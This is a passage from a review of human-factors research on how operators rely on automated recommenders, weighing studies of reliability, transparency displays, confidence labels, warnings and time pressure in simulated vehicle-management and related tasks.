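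In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, people judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange dots with help from an automated aid. The aid reported its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how well people used the aid, although combining two opinions efficiently requires knowing how strong each one is. Missing information about the aid's certainty was therefore not the main obstacle, at least in that task.

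Part of the explanation may be a simpler habit of averaging one's own estimate with the machine's. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) had 89 participants estimate a quantity by eye, see a machine's estimate, and then answer again (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). A simple average of the two estimates described their behaviour well.

Averaging a person's estimate with a machine's works well when the two are about equally accurate. But suppose the person is typically off by 2 units and the machine by 1. If their errors are independent, an even average is typically off by 1.12, which is worse than using the machine's estimate alone. Giving the machine's estimate four times as much weight as the person's would reduce the error to 0.89. The finding doesn't transfer directly to an operator choosing between two vehicles, because the operator can't average them.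 A comparable mistake would be for operators to give their own answer the same weight whether the recommender is right 65% or 90% of the time.

### A recommender that is right 65% or 90% of the time

Gegoff and colleagues (2023) compared these two levels of reliability in the UV management task. They randomly assigned 193 participants to four groups of 48 or 49. Each group used either the 65% or the 90% recommender, with either the medium or the high transparency display, for 120 missions. Only the high transparency display shows how the recommender adjusted its scores for factors such as rain and traffic.

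The researchers also warned users of the 65% recommender that errors might be relatively common, and users of the 90% recommender that errors might happen occasionally. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from these warnings as well as from participants' experience with the recommender.

| Measure | 65% recommender | 90% recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (strict definition) | .88 | .93 |
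| Correct rejection rate, high transparency only | .76 | .65 |
| Time for a correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 3.14 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 56.3 | 68.7 |

Participants trusted the 90% reliable recommender more and decided faster with it, as the monitoring models predict, but their trust was only just above the middle of the scale. Perceived workload did not differ reliably between the two recommenders, although the models predict that it should.

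The effect of reliability on hit rates depended on how transparent the display was. With medium transparency, participants' hit rates were about one standard deviation lower with the 65% reliable recommender than with the 90% reliable one. With high transparency, there was no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that seeing how the recommender reached its advice kept people from underusing the less reliable recommender, because they could judge each recommendation by its contents as well as by the recommender's record.

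That conclusion depends on the study's strict definition of a hit, which also required participants to judge the recommender's information correctly. The 65% recommender gave inaccurate information on 42 of the 120 missions and the 90% recommender on 12, so participants might have scored fewer hits with the 65% recommender simply because they had more errors to miss.

On 90 of the missions, the recommender's output was identical in both reliability conditions, and the effects on those missions were the same or stronger, so a difference in the number of faulty figures can't explain the result. But participants who had learned to distrust the 65% recommender might have accepted its correct plan while wrongly marking sound information as inaccurate. This would lower the strict hit rate even though no correct plan was rejected. The result therefore shows that high transparency prevented some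 kind of unwarranted doubt, but it is uncertain how much of that doubt led people to reject correct plans.

Correct rejections followed a different pattern. With high transparency, participants overrode 76% of the wrong recommendations from the recommender that was 65% reliable, but only 65% of those from the one that was 90% reliable. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference, and participants overrode 67% of the more reliable recommender's wrong recommendations. High transparency therefore did not help participants override more of the wrong advice from the more reliable recommender than medium transparency did.

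The gap between .76 and .65 is weaker evidence than the hit-rate result. It comes from a planned comparison, but neither the overall effect of reliability on correct rejections nor its interaction with transparency was significant. The reported p-value of .02 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .04. The correct-rejection rate for the 90% recommender is also imprecise, because each participant who used it saw at most 12 wrong plans.

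Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the high display less closely when the recommender was usually right. The faster decisions fit this explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants skipped the extra information or looked at it and misunderstood it. A related explanation is that participants compared the recommender's reliability with their confidence in themselves. Students in the 2024 experiment were 82 to 84% accurate in practice without help, so a 65% recommender would be worse than a typical student and a 90% one better. Gegoff and colleagues could not test this because they gave participants only 20 unaided practice missions and included no unaided condition in the experiment.

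A more reliable recommender can lead to fewer mistakes even when operators' correct rejection rate is lower, because it makes fewer errors, though operators are more likely to miss any given one. Suppose one recommender picks the wrong vehicle on 35 missions in 100 and operators override 76% of those recommendations. They will accept about 8 wrong plans. If another picks the wrong vehicle on 10 missions in 100 and operators override 65% of those recommendations, they will accept only 3 or 4.

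Gegoff and colleagues found only two earlier experiments that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, participants supervised a simulated swarm (a large group of vehicles that coordinate among themselves) with advice that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Participants with the 90% advice accepted more correct recommendations, trusted the system more, and misused it more. They also accepted advice without verifying it more often, which is more direct evidence of reduced checking than decision times are.

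In both the swarm and UV experiments, people caught a smaller share of errors when the advice was usually right. The swarm experiment found no interaction between reliability and transparency, and showing the reasoning helped by a similar amount at both reliability levels. Of the two, only the UV experiment suggests that transparency especially protects against disuse of a poor recommender, and its strict definition of a hit may account for part of that difference. In the other earlier experiment, participants monitored a simulated squad of soldiers with a robotic member that was 67% or 100% reliable. Higher reliability increased trust and affected nothing else.

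### Learning how reliable the advice is

Operators can adapt to a recommender's reliability only if they have some idea of how reliable it is. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues, in which 260 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and then estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

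In most of the experiments, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one, the aid was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% of the time for the next 40, and then 90% again. In another, its reliability alternated between 95% and 55%. Participants' estimates of its reliability moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true figure and never fully caught up. The aid's most recent answer also strongly affected these estimates.

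A simple learning model called the delta rule gives recent events this kind of weight:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose an operator believes the aid is right 90% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1, so each outcome moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward 1 if the aid was right or toward 0 if it was wrong. One failure cuts the estimate to 81%, and it takes seven correct answers in a row to bring it back above 90%. An operator who weighs all experience equally and has seen 36 correct answers out of 40 would drop only to 88% after another failure. Strickland and colleagues point out that models of the second kind can't explain why recent events matter so much.

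They compared these accounts with several others. In one, people learn through a fast and a slow process at the same time and switch to the fast one when the aid surprises them. In another, people keep their estimate until it seems clearly wrong, then change it all at once. In the memory-based accounts, people judge the aid from a few past cases they happen to recall.

Whichever account is right, operators' reliance on a recommender lags behind changes in its reliability. If fog suddenly makes the recommender less reliable, the operator will keep accepting its advice at the old rate for a while. After the fog clears, they may go on rejecting good advice. Giving recent events more weight shortens the lag, but then one unlucky failure can make people less willing to accept advice from a recommender that has not changed. Participants in these experiments also learned the correct answer every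 time, an advantage that operators in the field often lack.

### Confidence labels on each recommendation

If operators are slow to learn when advice is unreliable, the recommender could display its confidence in each recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 131 students and a recommender that was right on 75% of missions. About half the students saw a label on each mission, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and were taught that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. Both figures were accurate, and each label appeared on half the missions.

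| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations per 100 missions | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | 5 | 20 |
| Hit rate | .91 | .87 |
| Correct rejection rate | .64 | .74 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.53 | −0.23 |
| Time for a correct decision | 10.3 s | 12.0 s |

Participants clearly used the labels. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, they took longer, caught more wrong advice, and rejected more correct advice. But d′ was about the same under both labels, so they were more willing to disagree without being better at telling when they should. Overall, the group with labels did no better than the group without them, with hit rates of .89 and .88, correct rejection rates of .72 and .73, and d′ of 1.98 and 1.99.

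Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out, since each appeared equally often. This explains why the labels did not change participants' overall tendency to agree. It doesn't fully explain why accuracy stayed the same, because an operator who agrees more when the advice is better and less when it is worse should be somewhat more accurate, even if their average tendency to agree does not change.

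However, the labels probably improved decisions only slightly, unless they also led people to check better. For someone with a d′ of 1.85 who counts both kinds of error as equally bad, the best single threshold without labels gives about 85.9 correct decisions per 100 missions. Using the best threshold for each label raises this to about 87.6.

Participants also used only part of that potential. The best c for this person would be about −0.22 under "somewhat confident" and −1.19 under "highly confident". Participants averaged −0.23 and −0.53, so they were almost exactly right in the first case but leaned toward agreement much less than they should have in the second. Accepting every "highly confident" recommendation would have given 45 right decisions out of 50, slightly more than the 44 or so participants managed. They may have cared more about avoiding wrong advice than this calculation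 assumes, in which case their caution was reasonable.

Confidence labels seem to help in some settings. Tatasciore and colleagues discuss an experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter in which pilots used advice from an automated aid to deal with ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Advice was right 89% of the time when the aid's confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was sensible because most of it was wrong, but this meant they also rejected the advice that was correct.

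Whether low-confidence advice is right more or less than half the time probably matters a lot. Advice labeled 60% reliable is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the label alone can never justify an override. At best, it is a reason to look more closely. A 25% label can justify an override without further checking. Experimenters could test this by varying the reliability of the low-confidence advice from well below 50% to well above it, while keeping the task the same.

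Participants in the 2024 experiment also had no other task. In earlier studies, people did benefit from alarms with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" as well as "too high", but they were doing a second task at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that labels help more when people can't check everything, because they show where a check is most likely to be useful. This fits the value-of-checking model well, but participants in the 2024 experiment didn't have to choose which recommendations to check. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission and typically used less than half of it.

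Confidence labels help only if the recommender can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the labels to missions so that the percentages would be correct. A real recommender that leaves the rain out of its calculation may not lower its confidence, because it lacks the information that would show the mistake. It would then label wrong advice "highly confident", and the 2024 results suggest that people would check that advice less and accept it more often.

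### Warnings about misplaced trust

Another approach is to warn operators when their trust seems inappropriate. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in another UV management experiment. When their trust was inappropriate, operators in one group received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. Another group received no feedback. The feedback did not make operators' decisions more accurate, whether transparency was low or high.

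There are at least two plausible reasons. Participants may already have been checking as much as they thought worthwhile, and a reminder doesn't make a check quicker or more likely to find an error. Or they may have checked more but still made mistakes, because the message didn't tell them which figure to look at. A record of what participants looked at before and after each warning would help show which explanation is right.

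## Does showing the recommender's reasoning help operators override the right cases?

Seeing the recommender's calculations might help an operator find which figure is wrong, which a warning to check carefully does not identify. Designers of transparent displays therefore expect them to help operators accept more correct recommendations and override more wrong ones.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how showing the reasoning could help. A planning system displays the three constraints behind its plan. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the system can't access, that one of the constraints no longer matters, and can tell the system to ignore it and plan again. Without the list, the operator might never learn that a better plan was available.

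A display of the recommender's reasoning can help only operators who compare it with something else, such as the map or a message from the commander. A fuller display could also make operators agree more with both good and bad advice, because an operator who sees that the recommender has accounted for the traffic and the wind may be satisfied before noticing that it missed the rain.

### Defending a base with several vehicles

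Some of the early support for transparency came from a simulated base defence experiment reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants gave orders to a mixed group of air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup, and participants had to choose the better one based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities.

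Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The basic display showed only the plans. Another added the reasoning behind them, and the most detailed display showed the plans, the reasoning, and projected outcomes with their uncertainty. The recommended plan was wrong on three of the eight missions in each block.

As the display showed more information, participants performed better, trusted the software more and rated it as more usable, without any increase in workload or response time. In their review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) report that participants accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

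The recommended plan was right only 62.5% of the time, so participants had good reason to check it. The software made mistakes because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants could compare that information with the displayed reasoning and see that the plan didn't account for it. In the UV management task, a mistake is usually a missing symbol or one wrong number among several right ones. Noticing that a plan doesn't account for the commander's intent may well be easier than noticing a +4 that should be +8.

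Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) reported a similar base-defence experiment in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. According to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues, participants again chose the correct plan more often when the display showed more information. The review also describes *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021), which used a task much closer to the UV management task. Participants chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, search time and fuel consumption, with advice from software called the Recommender. More transparency again led to more accurate decisions.

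Gegoff and colleagues note, however, that in some earlier experiments greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the advice. Participants overrode no more of the wrong recommendations than with less transparency, and sometimes fewer.

Telling people how uncertain the projections are seems to add little. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) describes two studies in which trust rose with transparency but rose no further when the display also showed uncertainty. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern among people monitoring a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Showing the robot's projections helped people understand its reasoning and predict what it would do, but also showing the uncertainty brought no further benefit.

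### Letting operators ask for the fuller display

People may study information more thoroughly if they asked for it, because asking suggests they expect it to be useful. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the UV management task and a recommender that was right 80% of the time. Each participant completed 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display, and 50 in which they could choose between the two.

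In Experiment 1, participants rated the mission's difficulty after the six-second preview, then chose a display before seeing the advice. In Experiment 2, they started each mission with the low display and could click for the fuller one at any time.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 88 |
| Missions on which they chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| Participants who never chose it | 12 | 21 |
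| Participants who always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Participants who used both displays | 57 | 55 |

Participants used the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions, even though it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues attribute this to a preference for avoiding mental effort. Participants were more willing to make the effort on hard missions. In Experiment 1, they rated the missions on which they chose the fuller display 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others.

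Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than having either display all the time. In Experiment 1, participants also rated their workload higher when they had the choice, perhaps because choosing takes some effort. The difference did not appear in Experiment 2, where participants rated their workload after every mission instead of at the end of a block.

Comparing accuracy on missions where people chose the fuller display with accuracy on missions where they did not can mislead, because people may choose it for harder missions. Suppose the fuller display raises accuracy on hard missions from 70% to 80%, and people choose it only for those. If they get 92% of the easy missions right with the low display, the fuller display will appear to reduce accuracy by 12 points, although it helps. For this reason, Tatasciore and colleagues do not conclude that participants used the fuller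 display too little.

Participants may also have chosen the fuller display when a mission seemed hard, although it is most useful when the recommendation is wrong. A mission can be hard for the operator without the recommender being more likely to make a mistake. In Experiment 1, participants had to choose before they saw the recommendation, so odd-looking advice could not prompt them to request the fuller display. In Experiment 2 it could, but their accuracy still did not improve. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest giving operators a difficulty score based on their own past performance, but a score based on the recommender's past failures might be more useful.

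Letting operators choose whether to see the extra information could still save time. In an earlier multi-vehicle study that Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, participants asked for it on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, and were about as accurate.

### Two null results and what the six experiments show together

Both experiments also compared the high and low displays directly. In the group's earlier experiments, people were better at telling correct advice from wrong with the high display, but neither new experiment found a significant difference in sensitivity (d′). The researchers had calculated that 73 participants would give a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the usual size, so small samples are not an obvious explanation.

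In Experiment 1, participants accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the high display and 88% with the low one. Their response bias (c) moved from −0.30 to −0.48, so they became more inclined to agree. They also overrode slightly fewer wrong recommendations with the high display, but the difference was not significant. On its own, Experiment 1 looks more like a shift toward agreement than an improvement in judgement.

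Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the fuller display may have added less because the six-second preview gave participants a head start on working out which factors mattered. They also suggest that switching between high and low displays from one mission to the next in Experiment 1 may have kept participants from learning to use either efficiently. Experiment 2 removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions.

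These changes brought the results closer to the earlier ones, and the null result in Experiment 2 was very close to a positive one. A test for any difference in sensitivity among the low, high and self-selected displays gave a p-value of .07, just above the usual .05 threshold, so the researchers did not test the high display against the low one in the main analysis. When they later calculated that difference for a pooled analysis, its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

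Practice may matter too. In the first block of Experiment 2, participants did equally well with either display. In the last block, those using the high display had higher sensitivity, by about 0.6 standard deviations, and made correct decisions faster. People may need about a hundred missions to learn where to look on the fuller display. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one of many follow-up tests, comparing two groups of about 29 people each.

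The order of the displays could also have hidden a benefit. Someone who starts with the high display can see that the recommender tends to leave out factors or get their size wrong. They may then look for the same mistakes on the low display, which would make the displays appear more similar than they are. Showing each participant only one display would avoid this problem, but would require many more participants.

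Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled the differences between high and low transparency from six of the group's experiments, including these two. They gave more weight to experiments with more precise results and allowed for the true effect to differ from one experiment to another. Not every experiment contributed to every measure. On average, the high display had these effects:

| Measure | Effect of high transparency compared with low |
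|---|---|
| Hit rate | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | No significant difference |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Higher |
| Tendency to agree | Stronger |
| Time for a correct decision | Shorter |
| Perceived workload | Lower |
| Trust and usability ratings | Higher |

The pooled analysis includes both null results, which makes it more credible than a count of the successful experiments. But all six experiments came from one research group and used one task, so pooling them cannot show whether the effects depend on that task.

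### How sensitivity can rise without more overrides

People became better at telling good advice from bad but did not override more of the bad. This can happen because sensitivity depends on the hit rate as well as the false alarm rate. Suppose a fuller display raises the hit rate from .86 to .91 while participants still override 72% of wrong recommendations. The figures below are invented, but close to those in the group's 2024 experiment.

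| | Low display | High display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .86 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .72 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.66 | 1.92 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Correct advice wrongly rejected, per 100 missions | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Wrong advice wrongly accepted, per 100 missions | 5.6 | 5.6 |

With a recommender that is right 80% of the time, participants make four fewer mistakes per 100 missions, and all four avoided mistakes are rejections of good advice. The higher sensitivity and the stronger lean toward agreement both reflect the same increase in the hit rate, the share of good advice that participants accept.

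In signal detection terms, one possible reason for this pattern is that people are better at judging the advice but also demand less evidence before accepting it. Better judgement would raise correct rejections and the lower threshold would reduce them, so the two effects could cancel out. In the example, participants with the higher sensitivity who kept their original lean of −0.25 would override about 76% of wrong recommendations instead of 72%.

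The display may also change how people check. Suppose an operator who works out every answer alone is right 85% of the time, whether or not the recommender is right. They will accept 85% of the good advice and override 85% of the bad. With the high display, they might stop working out the answer and instead compare the recommender's symbols and numbers with the map. If three factors matter and they compare only two, they will still accept all the good advice, leaving aside harmless errors. But if the mistake is equally likely to be in any of the three factors, they will catch only two-thirds of the bad advice. Their overall accuracy would rise from 85% to about 93%, even though they caught fewer of the recommender's mistakes.

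The pooled results fit either account, or a mix of both. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need to know which factors each participant compared with the map. If people who compare every factor still accept wrong advice, they are misjudging what they see. If most wrong acceptances come from people who compared only some factors, a simpler layout might help more than extra information.

### Information with and without a recommendation

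In most transparency experiments, the extra information comes with a recommendation, so it is hard to tell what effect the information would have alone. Some researchers argue that people would use the information better without a recommendation, because they would have to work out an answer themselves instead of judging the software's. Gegoff and colleagues tested this idea in 2025.

In one experiment, 142 students were assigned to three groups. One group of 46 saw only the basic mission information, another group of 48 also saw bar graphs of the scores the software calculated for each vehicle, and the remaining 48 saw those graphs and the calculations behind the scores. Everyone completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The graphs sometimes contained mistakes even when no recommendation appeared.

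The extra information seemed to help more when participants also had a recommendation, the opposite of what Gegoff and colleagues expected. Among participants who received recommendations, those with the extra information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, about half a standard deviation better than those without it. Among participants who received no recommendations, those with the extra information were right 86% of the time, which was not significantly better than those without it.

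The experiment does not establish that information helps only when a recommendation comes with it. The benefit of information was significant with recommendations and non-significant without them, but the interaction between information and recommendation, which directly tests whether those benefits differ, was not significant (p = .28). The results give weak support to the idea that removing recommendations makes the information less useful, and none to the idea that it makes the information more useful.

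Participants seemed to study the information slightly more carefully when they had no recommendation. They correctly judged whether it was accurate on 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference might be larger in a task that did not ask about the information on every mission, since being asked encourages people to check.

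The type of information had a much clearer effect on speed and effort. The figures below are averages across missions with and without recommendations.

| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Final scores only | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Final scores and working | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

Participants took longer when they saw only final scores, probably because they had to redo the sums to check them, whereas they could match the working against the map. The more detailed display was therefore easier to use. Participants also trusted the software more when they could see its working, although their average rating was only 2.57 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for final scores alone.

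The full display looks faster and easier to use than a display of final scores, but no faster than having no extra information. A claim that transparency reduces workload therefore means little unless we know what the other participants saw.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found 17 that met their criteria. In six of them, people had to respond to the automation's proposals, as they do in the UV management task. Three of these six found that transparency improved both the acceptance of correct proposals and the rejection of wrong ones, while one found no effect on accuracy. None found a change in workload. Response times became longer in one study and shorter in two others, and did not change in another.

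This is more encouraging about wrong advice than the Western Australian group's pooled analysis. But the review summarises the direction of each study's results rather than combining effect sizes, because many of the studies reported their statistics too poorly. It also includes a worrying result from airline pilots who worked as ground operators and had to divert aircraft to other landing sites. The pilots did less to verify a planning tool's proposals when the tool was more transparent. The display may have made verification more efficient or led them to skip it.

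Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report that a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency had a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. It also found that transparency made people depend on the automation more. When the automation is usually right, people can become much more accurate by following it more often, so a large gain in overall accuracy does not show that they catch more of its mistakes.

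The benefits may also depend on how much the automation does by itself. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator. Transparency helped when it concerned individual controllers and protection systems, but not when the automation carried out whole procedures and showed its activities on separate displays. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews in that experiment detected fewer deviations in the plant and did less to verify its state, possibly because the new displays drew attention away from the plant. An operator supervising several vehicles could face the same problem if the recommender's reasoning appears far from the map.

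### Advice on avoiding a collision at sea

Pharmer and colleagues studied two other forms of transparency, explaining the advice beforehand and showing the aid's confidence. Students steered a simulated ship that might collide with another, and an automated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to choose a manoeuvre. The rules they had learned favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, so a recommendation to turn left could easily look like a mistake.

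In Experiment 1, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that the aid considered the rules as well as safety and efficiency. Students followed its correct recommendations to turn 72% of the time. The researchers compare this with 66% in an earlier study, in which the aid did not consider the rules. They report a larger increase for left turns, from 48% to 61%, and conclude that the explanation helped people use the aid.

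That conclusion is doubtful because the aid's calculations had changed as well as the explanation, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two versions. The paper also gives a second set of figures for the earlier study, with overall compliance at 71% and compliance with left turns at 63%, which would leave almost no improvement. The two sets of figures may refer to different trials, but the paper does not make this clear.

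Experiment 2 was a fairer test. The researchers gave 56 students the same recommendations and showed about half of them the aid's confidence as a percentage. Seeing the percentage made no significant difference.

| | With confidence shown | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct recommendations | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong recommendations | 60.6% | 51.3% |

Students who saw the confidence figures followed more of the wrong recommendations, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the sample was small and only eight recommendations were wrong.

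The confidence figures also understated how much the aid's reliability varied. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but showed a confidence of 75 to 80%. On the hardest, it was right 58% of the time and showed 65 to 69%. A student who trusted these figures would have had little reason to treat the two cases differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weak, poorly matched confidence figures than about whether accurate ones could help. Even without the figures, students could apparently tell that some advice was less reliable, since the two groups combined followed 81% of recommendations on the easiest problems and 64% on the hardest.

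### Army aviators and the cost of an extra panel

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025) contains the strongest recent warning about workload. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 24 rated Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a simple cockpit simulation: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, and balancing the fuel in two tanks.

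Software estimated each aviator's workload from the demands of the tasks. When the estimate got too high, the software either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for changing control, and let aviators adjust some of the settings. In the opaque condition, aviators saw only the switches for automating each task. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session with each combination of display and method of handing over control.

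Vogl and colleagues conclude from ten combined measures, including ratings, physical signs and task performance, that the transparent panel increased workload. They recommend hiding the panel by default and letting aviators call it up when they need it. However, the averages in their report do not clearly show that workload increased. The table below averages the results across the two methods of handing over control.

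| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rated after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rated during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Increase in pupil size, a sign of effort | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Score for watching the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Accuracy in predicting what would happen next | .29 | .63 |

Aviators rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel. Their pupils widened less with it, which would normally suggest less effort. On average, they were better with the panel at watching the lights and at predicting what would happen next, but the report's summary states that the panel made them worse at both. A combined measure can reveal patterns that individual averages do not, but it can't explain this contradiction, which is about the same scores. Until someone resolves it, the report is weak evidence that transparency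 increases workload.

The panel also explained why the software would take over a task, rather than why it chose a particular vehicle. Aviators did not have to use it to find a mistake in a plan, and the main measures did not include how often they rejected bad advice. The experiment raises a fair concern about adding another panel for someone already watching four tasks, but it does not test whether that panel would help them override the right recommendations.

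### Which mistakes transparency reduces

The best-supported benefit of showing the recommender's reasoning is less disuse, meaning that people reject less of its good advice. The pooled analysis of six experiments shows this most directly. The 2023 finding that high transparency protected hit rates when the recommender was less reliable is also consistent with this, but that study's strict definition of a hit makes the result harder to interpret.

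The evidence that transparency reduces misuse is mixed. Participants in the base-defence experiment by Mercado and colleagues rejected more wrong plans with fuller displays, but the pooled analysis found no significant improvement in correct rejections. It may have missed a benefit, because each participant in the two 2025 experiments saw only about ten wrong recommendations with each display.

The type of mistake may explain some of the disagreement. Showing the reasoning could help operators notice that a plan ignores something they already know, but help much less with finding one wrong number in a long calculation. The recommender was also wrong more often in the base-defence experiment, which gave people more reason to look for mistakes. Researchers could separate these explanations by using both types of mistake in one task and varying how often they occur.

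Rejecting good advice less often would still be valuable in many operations. With a recommender that is right 80% of the time, raising the hit rate by five points prevents as many mistakes as raising the correct rejection rate by twenty. In the earlier example with hit rates of .86 and .91, the fuller display cuts total mistakes by 24%. But if accepting a wrong plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the display cuts total harm by only 12%, because people accept as many wrong plans as before.

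## What do time pressure, other tasks and high stakes do to checking?

Participants in most of the earlier experiments had enough time, no other work and little to lose. An operator guarding a harbour might have ten seconds to check a recommendation while also dealing with a stuck ground vehicle, and a mistake could leave a fuel pier unprotected.

A deadline limits how much an operator can check, and other tasks give the operator other uses for the time a check takes. Both should therefore reduce checking. High stakes should increase it, because a successful check then avoids more harm.

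### Two ways a deadline can act

A deadline can make an operator gather less information, and it can also lower the amount of evidence the operator requires before answering. Evidence accumulation models represent the second effect as lower thresholds. The counter for one of the answers then reaches its threshold sooner, and chance has more influence over which answer that is.

Two hypothetical operators illustrate the predicted effect of each change. The first compares the recommender's factors with the map one at a time and accepts the recommendation unless something doesn't match. The recommender's mistakes are equally likely to be in any of three factors. The second operator forms an impression from a series of glances at the screen, each of which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and responds once one answer is ahead by a set number of glances.

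| What changes under the deadline | Good advice accepted | Bad advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The first operator compares two factors instead of three | 100% → 100% | 100% → 67% |
| The second operator requires a lead of two glances instead of three, for either answer | 93% → 84% | 93% → 84% |
| The second operator requires a lead of only one glance to accept, but still three to override | 93% → 95% | 93% → 59% |

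If the deadline lowers the evidence an operator requires both to accept and to reject a recommendation, hits and correct rejections fall together. But a hurried operator may require less evidence only to accept, because the recommender has already proposed an answer. That operator then keeps accepting good advice but lets more bad advice through, much like one who ran out of time to compare the factors.

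Hit rates and correct rejection rates therefore can't always show how a deadline affected checking. It would help to know what operators looked at and when they stopped. An operator still comparing factors when time runs out has too little time, whereas one who answers with several seconds left has settled for less evidence.

It is often sensible to accept weaker evidence as a deadline approaches, because an operator who is still undecided when it arrives may lose the chance to choose. Operators who are unsure exactly when the deadline falls have to start accepting weaker evidence earlier, which is a reason to show a countdown.

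Time pressure may also make people less consistent without changing what they attend to. Seitz, Rieskamp and Jarecki (2023), in *Time pressure affects response precision but not psychological similarity*, found this when people judged items with several features. Under pressure, people seemed to compare the items the same way, but turned their beliefs into answers less precisely. An operator affected like this would accept good advice less often and override bad advice less often, even after looking at everything relevant.

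### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission in the UV management task and compared displays with lower and higher transparency. With 12 seconds, participants used the recommender less accurately and rated their workload higher. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe the loss of accuracy as a lower rate of detecting the recommender's errors.

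Twelve seconds is short for this task. Correct decisions took between 10 and 17 seconds on average in the confidence-label experiment and the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, which both allowed more time. A 12-second limit would therefore interrupt many decisions. The deadline probably reduced how much information participants gathered, although they may also have lowered their standards.

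With higher transparency, participants used the recommender more accurately, trusted it more and found it more usable. But higher transparency did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit. Suppose the shorter limit lowers accuracy from 80% to 74% with the basic display and from 85% to 79% with the fuller one. The fuller display is better at both limits, but accuracy drops six points with either display. A designer could still reasonably choose the fuller display for an operator in a hurry, but shouldn't expect it to make up for the missing time.

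This is a little surprising, because in the group's pooled results people made correct decisions faster with the fuller display. If that display makes checking quicker, a short deadline should matter less. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. For example, participants might glance at the graphs without comparing them with the map.

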